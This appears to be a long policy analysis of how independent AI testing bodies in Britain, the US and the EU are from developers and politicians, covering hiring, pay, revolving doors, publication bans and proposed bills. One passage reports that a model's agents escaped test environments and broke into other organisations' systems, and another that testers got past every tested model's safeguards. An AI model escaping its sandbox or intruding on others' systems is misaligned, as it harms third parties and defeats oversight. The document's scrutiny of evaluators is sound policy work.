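*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI cannot legally compel a company to share a model. In September 2026, AISI lost access twice. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it first, although similar American organisations had been able to. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release. Later that month, *Politico* reported that the White House had asked developers to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI's access returned after 17 days.

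AISI depends on the policy of a foreign government as well as the companies' goodwill. In June the United States temporarily barred foreign users from two Anthropic models. Because of such restrictions, a developer that is willing to work with AISI may be unable to do so.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that it will see a model before release or hear about an incident. Nor does it guarantee that anyone will act if AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The MPs listed ten gaps in British law and policy, including the lack of powers to obtain models or halt their deployment. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had said in August that he would look at regulation if it seemed likely to help, according to ITPro's *Reports: UK could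 consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*.

AISI would depend less on companies' goodwill if it had the power to obtain models. If it could stop a release, companies would also have much more reason to influence its staff. At present, a lenient evaluator can spare a company only some embarrassment and perhaps some extra work.

### Hiring by exception

British civil service posts normally go to the best candidate in a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, enforces this rule. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Commission exempt an appointment when the needs of the service justify an exemption or when the appointment is part of a government employment scheme.

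AISI asked the Civil Service Commission for help in 2024. It wanted people with skills it could not find elsewhere in government, who were used to starting a job about a week after applying. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the solution, Class Approvals, which allow AISI to hire a limited number of people without the usual competition if the jobs and the method of recruitment stay within agreed limits. Candidates must pass technical and behavioural interviews, and the Commission monitors AISI's compliance with the conditions. After AISI improved its processes and reporting, the Commission raised the number of exceptions AISI could use, and it has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations. The Commission publishes the exceptions it approves at Pay Band 2 and above, which covers senior posts but not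 the typical researcher.

These exceptions weaken open competition more than they weaken selection by ability. According to the AI Security Institute's careers page, technical applicants take one or two skills assessments, such as a coding test, and have two to four interviews. This process is closer to the Pendleton Act's practical examinations than to patronage. Unlike the customs managers who got around those examinations, the institute needs a regulator's consent for its exceptions and can make only a limited number of them.

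The Commission's supervision should also help, as a supervisory board did when Britain appointed colonial governors. But the Commission checks how AISI hires and doesn't assess whether its recruits already share the developers' outlook, which is the risk Kwak described.

The length of these appointments may matter more for independence than how AISI makes them. The Commission describes exceptions as a way to bring in specialist skills "for a fixed period". A researcher hired on those terms has passed a difficult test and lives on a public salary, but she lacks the tenure that Hegel and Weber thought an official needed. She knows from the start that she will have to find another job, and the companies whose models she tests are obvious potential employers.

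AISI still fills some posts in the ordinary way, through fair and open competition. It advertised one such post, *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, at £44,620. The successful candidate would work on recruiting and keeping scarce specialists, which the advertisement lists among the top priorities of AISI's director and chief technical officer.

### Pay and pensions

Most of the AI Security Institute's technical offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, which is less than AI companies pay. Its *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for its cyber security team, divides this pay into an ordinary base salary and a technical allowance.

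| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £40,850 | £24,150–£34,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £48,540 | £36,460–£46,460 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £63,165 | £41,835–£51,835 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £76,475 | £48,525–£58,525 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £76,475 | £68,525 | £145,000 |

The allowance makes up 37 to 49 percent of the total. It lets AISI offer specialists far more than the usual civil service salary without raising everyone else's pay.

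AISI's pay package gives specialists less reason to stay for a whole career than Weber's official has, because a smaller share of their reward is tied to long service. They get a higher salary now, but AISI's pension contribution is 28.97 percent of base salary alone. For a Level 7 researcher, that is about £22,000 a year, compared with about £42,000 if the contribution were based on total pay.

The hope of a job at a developer could make these researchers stricter, as it seems to have done for many SEC lawyers, or more lenient, as it did for patent examiners. Finding a way past a model's safeguards takes skill, and a developer may want to hire the researcher who did it. But a researcher could soften a confidential report to a company without outsiders noticing. The hope of a job is therefore less worrying for the tests AISI publishes than for the advice it gives in private.

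### Staff from AI companies

AISI recruited several of its early leaders from the companies it tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, a research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Adam Beaumont, who served as interim director, came from government, where he had been chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ.

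Such people can tell when a company's explanation leaves something out, which officials at the New York Fed often could not. They may also arrive with old loyalties. If those loyalties fade as slowly as they did among the SEC's filing reviewers, some people on short appointments may leave AISI before that happens.

Some of these leaders have since left their posts. AISI's careers page lists Irving as a former chief scientist and Yarin Gal, an academic, as a former research director, but does not name their next employers. Leung gave up her full-time roles at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she remained as vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. While she was AISI's chief technology officer, she was also the prime minister's adviser on AI, so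 the same person was responsible for both technical testing and policy advice to the government.

### Ian Hogarth's investments

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, owned shares in AI companies when he became chair of the original taskforce in June 2023. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025) records what he agreed with the department's most senior official.

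He sold his shares in Anthropic and in two smaller AI companies, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in another, Faculty, although the department did not consider it a conflict. The sale price was the shares' value in June 2023, when he became chair, so he did not profit from any later rise. He kept his shares in Stability AI, which was also within the taskforce's scope, but arranged to make no personal gain from them.

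Hogarth also agreed to stand aside from purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share confidential information with his outside businesses. He remained a partner at the investment firm Plural. He does not take part in its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within AISI's scope, although the agreement exempts passive minority holdings through funds.

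The fixed sale price is the strongest of these measures. Without it, Hogarth could have gained from any AISI decision that raised a company's value before he sold. The promise about confidential information is harder to enforce, because a chair who learns which kinds of AI are advancing fastest cannot forget it when considering investments. The agreement also does not cover his friendships in the industry.

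### The rules on leaving government

British officials who leave for outside jobs must follow the Business Appointment Rules, which are meant to protect the integrity of government. They may need approval for the job, and approval can come with conditions such as a waiting period or a ban on lobbying. The government of the day sets the rules, according to the Institute for Government. The main American restrictions, by contrast, are part of criminal law.

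The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments advised on the jobs that former ministers and the most senior officials wanted to take after leaving government. In September 2025 it wrote to Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister, about his application to become a paid adviser to Anthropic (ACOBA's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025)). The government closed the committee on 13 October and divided its work among other bodies.

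| Who is leaving | Who considers the new job |
|---|---|
| Former ministers | The prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards |
| Director generals and officials above them, and the most senior special advisers | The Civil Service Commission |
| Other civil servants | Their own department, in the vast majority of cases |

The Civil Service Commission's *Advising on exits* (2025) states that the rules still apply to civil servants at every level. A panel of three commissioners and the head of the Commission oversees the senior cases. Politicians sat on the old committee but have no part in the Commission's advice (Markson, *Politicians won't be part of new civil service revolving-doors regulation system*, 2025). This should make it harder for a party to help or punish a departing official.

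The change makes little difference to most of AISI's researchers, who almost certainly rank below director general. Their own department would normally handle their applications, and it may be reluctant to be strict, because a strict decision could discourage specialists from joining AISI and annoy a developer whose cooperation it needs. Seniority is also a poor guide to risk, because a researcher who knows how AISI tests for dangerous abilities may be more useful to a developer than a much more senior official who has never seen the tests.

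### Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic

Matt Clifford, a co-founder of the investment firm Entrepreneur First, was an outside adviser to the government, not a career official. He represented the prime minister in preparations for the 2023 AI Safety Summit and joined AISI's advisory board that November. He later led the review behind the government's plan for AI and became the prime minister's AI opportunities adviser in January 2025. He had also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk research, since 2022.

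The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published his terms as adviser in *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025). They mostly concerned investments. During the appointment, he could not buy new stakes in AI companies or take part in public purchasing decisions. He also had to stay out of Entrepreneur First's investment decisions until ten weeks after he left. The published conditions did not bar him from later working for an AI developer. Even if the ten-week limit had covered jobs, it would have expired by late March 2026.

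In early September 2026, Clifford joined Anthropic to manage its relations with governments outside North America, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*. He planned to keep chairing ARIA. Stan (2026) reported in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* that a government department had reviewed the overlap between the two roles and agreed safeguards.

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September that the two roles created "a clear conflict of interest" (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). ARIA funds a good deal of AI research, and she asked how the government would stop Anthropic from learning commercially valuable information. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal.

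Clifford resigned from ARIA three days later, saying he did not want the new job to distract from its work. At the business secretary's request, he agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor, with safeguards against conflicts of interest (Jones (2026), in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). An Anthropic executive was therefore due to chair a public research agency for about two months.

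In Clifford's case, a department accepted an arrangement that lasted less than a week once an MP criticised it in public. This does not show that he favoured Anthropic while he advised the government. Parliament provided the kind of outside criticism that Hegel wanted, but only after the department had approved the arrangement. An ordinary researcher's move to Anthropic would probably attract much less attention.

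### Findings about companies that also cooperate

AISI has published findings that were probably unwelcome to companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on two years of tests and concluded that people could get around the safeguards of every system tested. It also credited companies with progress. The time testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The *Trends Report* was not meant to recommend policy, so it left politicians to decide what to do about the weaknesses.

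In 2026 AISI also criticised a named model, describing "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Anthropic's Mythos 5 after Anthropic admitted that its agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic kept the next version from AISI and gave ITPro no explanation, so it is unclear whether the criticism was a factor. Whatever the reason, AISI's staff now know that a company can shut them out after an unwelcome finding, and that knowledge would put pressure on them.

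AISI works closely with the companies it tests. It helps them strengthen their safeguards, and in return it learns how they develop their models and influences some of their safety decisions. The government has its own interests in these relationships. When it announced AISI's new name, it also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI for economic growth.

AISI therefore has the close ties and much of the expertise that Evans's embedded autonomy requires. It is less able to refuse a company, because it controls nothing that a developer needs. Cooperation also makes its findings hard to interpret. A company may fix a flaw because AISI reported it privately, which protects the public but leaves little evidence of whether AISI was tough.

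### Is AISI still fit for purpose?

The loss of access led to a wider argument about what AISI is for. In October, Taylor asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) whether AISI was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew louder. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI has been highly effective but can no longer rely on early access to models. They want it to do more research on verifying AI systems and to help build a British industry of private AI evaluators.

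That would give AISI work that no foreign government could stop, but it would also make AISI responsible for promoting an industry. An institute that had helped British evaluation firms grow might hesitate to say their work was poor. Cavanaugh and Camilleri partly avoid this problem by proposing that a separate accreditation body certify the firms, using requirements AISI helps write.

*Guardrails for growth* focuses on legal powers instead. It praises AISI's expertise but does not treat it as a substitute for rules that bind companies. The Business and Trade Committee, which produced the report, asked AISI for a meeting in July 2026. In September, its chair complained that AISI had taken almost two months to respond and had then proposed a date when members were away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). AISI's staff may just have been busy. But Weber expected officials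 to prefer a poorly informed parliament, and AISI's closeness to the prime minister makes scrutiny by MPs more important.

### The letter to the prime minister

On 30 November 2026, AISI published its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The directors believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it. They also wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would work for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

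The letter is good evidence that AISI's leaders will publicly doubt the safety methods of companies whose cooperation they need. It is weaker evidence that they would contradict those companies, because Anthropic's chief executive had himself called in September for governments to slow the pace of development.

It is even weaker evidence of independence from politicians. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes how Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter, quoted it to MPs and used it to support his plan for an international agreement on AI. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI and gave AISI the job of publishing proposed international standards. AISI therefore gained a larger role from its own warning, and Marx thought a bureaucracy would serve that kind of interest. The warning may still be correct, and AISI was open about its uncertainty. Publishing a finding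 that the prime minister and the developers both wanted to keep quiet would be a harder test of AISI's independence.

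## The US AI testing centre: dependence on political superiors

In June 2026, White House officials told AISI's American counterpart, CAISSI, to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department and tests models from many of the same companies as AISI does. No law sets out its duties or protects its director, and three successive people took charge of it between April and July. So far it has had more visible trouble with its political superiors than with the companies it tests.

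### An office without a law behind it

The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a name that includes President Trump's preferred term for AI.

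Congress has never formally authorised the centre, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* points out. A commerce secretary can therefore rename it or change its work without a vote in Congress. Its budget was $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

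Lutnick also made the centre the industry's main point of contact with the government for testing and joint research, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. Leading companies let it evaluate their most capable models before release, but they are not required to. The centre therefore has the close ties to industry that Evans thought officials needed, but it also has a reason to keep the companies happy, because any of them could stop sharing its models.

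At the end of September 2026, NIST listed all six of the centre's teams as not hiring. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, had told a House committee in July that the centre could use more money. He said that testing experts could easily earn more at a company, and that he wanted to attract them for "tours of duty". People on such tours would have the same reason as AISI's fixed-term researchers to think about their next employer.

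### Collin Burns's removal

In April 2026 Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic since December 2024, became the centre's director. Within days the White House asked him to resign. It did so after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government banned the company from the Pentagon in February, after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Some officials thought this feud explained the removal, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times.

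Burns's appointment did raise a conflict of interest, because he would have led tests of models that his recent colleagues had built. Loyalty to the industry took several years to fade among the SEC's filing reviewers, so a government could reasonably want a longer gap between the two jobs.

Such a conflict is usually handled without dismissal. Burns could have stood aside from tests of Anthropic's models and sold any shares he still held in the company, as Ian Hogarth did when he took over the British taskforce. A strict ban on recent company staff would exclude many of the best candidates. Nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026).

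A conflict-of-interest rule applies equally to every company and concerns what an official could gain or whom he might favour, whereas a political test concerns whether he is connected to someone the president regards as an opponent. The reported reason for removing Burns is compatible with both, but two facts suggest a political test. The administration removed him during a public feud with his former employer. It had also first entrusted AI policy to two venture capitalists, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, so it did not treat ties to the technology industry as disqualifying in general. However, Sacks and Krishnan gave policy advice and did not test particular companies' models, and the accounts of the White House's motive come from unnamed officials. The White House's treatment of a candidate who had just left OpenAI or Google would be better evidence.

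Whatever the motive, the removal gave the centre's staff reason to fear that finding an Anthropic model safe might look disloyal to the president. Political pressure can therefore bias officials against a company, much as receiving a share of fines once biased customs officers against merchants.

### The order to stop publishing

Chris Fall replaced Burns. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation.

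On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Republican senator Budd (2026) describes its main provisions in a letter to the White House. The treasury secretary and the heads of two security agencies, one of them the National Security Agency (NSA), were to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

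Within about a week, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented the order. The centre kept testing models internally. In May, White House officials had also made the centre take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

The administration was worried about national security. Models such as Anthropic's Mythos can carry out cyberattacks, and a detailed public report on their abilities might help an attacker. A White House spokeswoman said that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was protecting the public while promoting innovation. Sacks and other advisers worried instead that overzealous testing by any agency could slow the release of new models.

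Budd supported the security work but asked the White House to let the centre publish as much of its research as possible. He pointed out that its reports had revealed serious security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped American businesses avoid them. His objection carries some weight because he belongs to the president's party and shares the administration's concern about China. The order stopped all of the centre's public assessments, although withholding only the dangerous details of particular tests would have met much of the security concern.

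Some officials thought that Cairncross and his allies simply wanted more control over testing. Others complained that the executive order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. This looks like the competition between offices that Marx expected from a bureaucracy, which can arise without pressure from a company. The episode is strong evidence that political superiors can silence the centre, but only weak evidence that they wanted to protect a developer or hide a particular result.

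Secrecy also changes what evaluators can gain from being strict. Evaluators whose reports stay inside the government are in a position more like the patent examiners' than the SEC lawyers'. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* contrasts AI testing with car safety testing, where government researchers crash cars into walls and publish the results.

Some AI companies defended the centre. OpenAI discussed its importance with administration officials and published a policy blueprint that called for giving it more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, praised its sophisticated testing.

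OpenAI may have valued the centre's competence, but it also had a commercial reason to prefer the centre to security agencies, because the centre could not block a release, while the agencies might judge a model dangerous and delay it. Stigler would have expected a company to favour the less restrictive overseer. OpenAI's support for the centre is still only weak evidence of capture, because a company that wants credible tests would also defend a skilled tester.

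### Chris Fall's resignation

Fall resigned after three months. A Commerce Department official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University, became acting head of the centre as well. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November.

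Fall was in charge when the order to stop publishing arrived, but there is no public evidence that he left because of it, so we can infer little about political pressure from his departure alone. The long vacancy matters more, because the acting head also has an agency to run. A full-time director with some standing in the field would be better placed to argue against a White House order, or at least to insist on having it in writing.

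### Informal reports to the White House

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current employees. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said in a statement that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and asked his science and technology advisers for a report on the risks of AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force.

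Supporters argue that closer ties could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The British case lends this some support, because AISI gained a larger role after it moved closer to the prime minister. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, also objects to treating model safety as a national security matter. He argues that this favours secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

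An elected president is entitled to decide what the government does about a dangerous model, but has a much weaker claim to decide what a test of that model found. The Associated Press gave no example of the White House changing a finding. But the centre had stopped publishing, so outsiders would have had little chance of noticing such a change. The halt in publishing and the new reporting arrangement are therefore more worrying together than either would be alone.

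The arrangement's informality would also make it harder for Congress to establish who had given an order, because Raman remains formally in charge of staff who may be taking instructions from someone else. The British government announced AISI's move to the Cabinet Office, so MPs know which minister is responsible for it.

Unsettled testing methods also leave room for interference. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents act in the real world. When experts disagree about method, a superior can send back an unwelcome finding for more work without openly suppressing it.

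### Staffing terms in four bills

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to give government testing a basis in law. The table compares four of them. None had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who leads the work | Specialist staff | Money and timing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | A director whom the commerce secretary appoints | Up to 15 experts outside the normal hiring and pay rules | $20 million a year; the centre ends after five years | A House committee approved it unanimously in June |
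| Great American AI Act | A director whom the commerce secretary appoints | Any number of such experts | $100 million a year, plus fees; the centre ends after three years | Discussion draft from June |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | A new under secretary whom the commerce secretary appoints | No special hiring or pay powers | No funding set; 180 days to write the main rules | Representative Trahan revised it in November |
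| SAFE AI Act | The testing centre, with power for the commerce secretary to block a release | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Most measures start after 18 months | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

H.R. 9363 would let the commerce secretary pay its 15 experts as much as the vice president earns (House Science Committee, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363*, 2026). This would narrow the gap with private salaries, which Kratsios described as the main obstacle to recruitment. The secretary could also appoint these experts without the usual competition. Unlike with AISI's hiring exceptions, no outside body would supervise these appointments, so a secretary could use them to hire rare talent or to reward loyalty.

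The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) sets the same pay ceiling but no limit on the number of experts. It would also let the centre charge fees to large developers and private verifiers. The director would set the fees by regulation and could spend the money without another vote in Congress, so the centre would depend less on yearly budgets. Unlike a private verifier's clients, developers that disliked the centre's findings could not take their fees to another tester.

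Under H.R. 9363, the director may publish an evaluation but does not have to. Information a company provides can become public only with the company's consent, and no federal, state or local government may use it to regulate the company's related activities. The Great American AI Act draft has nearly the same consent clause.

A developer could plausibly argue that this covers test results that depend on access to an unreleased model. The centre would not have this problem with a Chinese model that anyone can download, so it could end up freer to criticise foreign developers than the American ones it works with most closely. One modest protection in H.R. 9363 is that publications should go through NIST's normal internal review where the director considers this practicable.

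Neither text gives the director a fixed term or protection from dismissal. H.R. 9363 requires only that the director have suitable experience. Both texts would let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council, which advises the president. That would help a director bypass an obstructive commerce secretary, but not an obstructive White House.

**The new under secretary.** Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported in July that the FRONTIER Act grew out of one part of the Great American AI Act. The version introduced that month does not mention the existing testing centre. It gives most of the work to an under secretary of commerce for AI security, which it creates in a single line of its definitions. The commerce secretary could appoint this under secretary without the Senate's confirmation, which the department's other under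 secretaries need. The new office would have to oversee the private verifiers without a budget or special power to hire experts. With so few specialists at the start, it would probably rely heavily on the verifiers and developers to understand the technology.

**Evaluators inside companies.** The draft SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The centre could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities. It could require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

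Testing by public employees may be practical because there are few companies to cover. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that, with roughly five frontier developers, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. But it warns that a requirement to test before release is effective only if the agency can keep up with every new model. If the centre had only the 15 special experts allowed by H.R. 9363, it could send three to each of five developers but would have none left at headquarters to check their work.

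Evaluators who work at a company every day would also face the same pressures of familiarity as bank examiners and nuclear inspectors, so the centre might need to rotate its evaluators. Their findings could delay a valuable product, which would give a developer more reason to win them over than it has with AISI's researchers.

The commerce secretary would make the final decision on whether to block a release. An evaluator could stand up to a developer and still be overruled by the secretary, just as FAA managers overruled their specialists on the 737 MAX.

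**Prospects.** H.R. 9363 has the broadest support on paper, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills approved in committee had reached the House floor. Representative Jay Obernolte, the sponsor of H.R. 9363, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million a year. He proposed that amount during the committee's debate but withdrew it because nobody yet knew exactly what the centre would need. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, though she says they are still talking.

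Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Those majorities are too small to override a presidential veto without Republican votes.

### Presidents' power to remove officials after Trump v. Slaughter

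Congress used to protect the heads of some regulators by letting a president remove them only for specific reasons. On 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices ruled against this arrangement in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and by law a president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. A 1935 decision, *Humphrey's Executor*, had upheld this protection for FTC commissioners.

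Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, and that officials who use that power act on the president's behalf, so he must be able to remove them. The FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. The Court therefore struck down the commissioners' protection from removal and overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision. The majority also doubted that such protection produces neutral experts, because officials who are free of the president's control often become more subservient to Congress.

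The three dissenting justices found the historical evidence much less clear. They predicted "chaos" for the courts and agencies that would have to apply the ruling, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Similar protections at dozens of other agencies are now legally vulnerable. The main exception is the Federal Reserve. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld its governors' protection because of the central bank's distinct history.

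The decision did not affect the testing centre's director, who already had no protection from dismissal. It matters more for any stronger body Congress might create. An AI commission that could block models or fine developers would almost certainly be using executive power, so a president could probably dismiss its members at will. The Court did not decide how much protection Congress may give "inferior officers", who work under a department head. A director appointed by the commerce secretary might be one.

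The majority also noted that some public bodies may have no executive power, and mentioned an earlier case about powers of an "investigative and informative nature". A body that only tested models and reported the results might be one of them, particularly if it worked for Congress, as GAO does. Congress may therefore be able to protect evaluators from the president only if it gives them no power over the companies. If evaluators could stop a dangerous release, a president could more easily control their leaders.

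The ruling's effect on ordinary civil servants is also unsettled. Lawfare notes that the majority did not address employees protected by civil service laws. The law professor Gillian Metzger told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the Court's language was exceptionally broad and made no exception for those protections, although other precedents still support them. In a separate case brought by Comans, a dismissed official, the administration has argued that the Constitution bars Congress from protecting senior career staff who make policy or run programmes, according to Lawfare. If the courts accept that argument, the centre's senior managers could lose their protection even if the administration never moves their jobs into Schedule Policy/Career.

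Congress can still influence how an agency works without limiting dismissals. The Congressional Research Service lists options including Senate confirmation for more officials and required procedures for agency decisions. Congress could require the testing centre's director to publish reports by a fixed date, instead of only permitting publication. A president could still dismiss a director over an unwelcome report, but the next director would have the same duty to publish it.

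## The European AI Office: permanent officials, contract staff and outside experts

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose AI models. The Commission's AI Office, which does this work, can therefore demand what the British and American testers have to request. It relies on permanent officials, staff on fixed-term contracts, experts on loan from national governments, an advisory panel and outside contractors. These groups face different pressures because they differ in employer or length of service.

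### What the AI Office can demand

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to document their models and summarise the content they used for training. Providers of the most advanced models must also reduce the risk of large-scale harm, for example from biological weapons or a loss of human control. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), these duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and older models generally have until August 2027 to comply. For the first year the AI Office could not enforce these duties, so it held informal talks with companies.

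Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can now require a provider to hand over documents and information, and can fine it for incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission demand access to the model and evaluate it, or appoint outside experts to do so. Under Article 93, it can tell the provider to fix a problem, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

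The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In the first, the Office asked providers, including some of the most advanced developers, about security, monitoring and independent outside evaluations. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined the informal talks. A company could therefore avoid the second kind of request by talking to the Office beforehand. This rewards openness, but it also gives companies a reason to build friendly relations with officials before any dispute begins.

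The AI Office's legal powers remove one pressure that AISI faces, because a developer cannot lawfully deny the Office access after an unwelcome finding. The powers do less to help its staff understand the information they receive. If staff cannot interpret it themselves, the Office, like the New York Fed, may depend on companies' friendly explanations. The powers also give developers more reason to influence staff, who could spare them a large fine.

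### Five ways to work for the AI Office

Only permanent officials have the secure career that Hegel and Weber described.

| Who | Length of service | Who pays | Main rules on interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent official, chosen by open competition | Normally until retirement | The EU | EU Staff Regulations |
| Temporary agent | Often a fixed term of up to six years | The EU | Mostly the same rules |
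| Contract agent | Up to six years in posts of this kind | The EU | Mostly the same rules |
| Seconded national expert | Normally up to four years, exceptionally six | The home employer pays the salary, and the Commission usually adds an allowance | Separate Commission rules; must take no instructions from the home employer |
| Scientific panel member | Two years, renewable | The Commission, but only for certain tasks | No job or contract with an AI provider during the term; public declaration of interests |

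Seconded experts usually come from a national administration and expect to return to it, which creates a risk that other staff mostly avoid. An expert from a country with a prominent AI company may know that her government wants the company to succeed, even if nobody instructs her. The secondments at Japan's nuclear regulator were more worrying because some of those staff belonged to regulated companies.

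Published counts of the AI Office's staff cover different groups. A Commission official put the total at about 145, according to the Swedish news report *EU blir världens AI-polis* (Dagens PS). Earlier in 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Just before enforcement began, the Commission said it was adding 38 people to monitor companies, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). By comparison, AISI has more than 100 technical staff.

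Much of the planned growth will be in temporary posts. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit have 71 people in total, and that the Commission expects about 40 contract posts to open in them during 2027. If all these posts are additional, at least 36 percent of the two units' staff will be on fixed-term contracts, even if all 71 current staff are permanent.

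### The Staff Regulations

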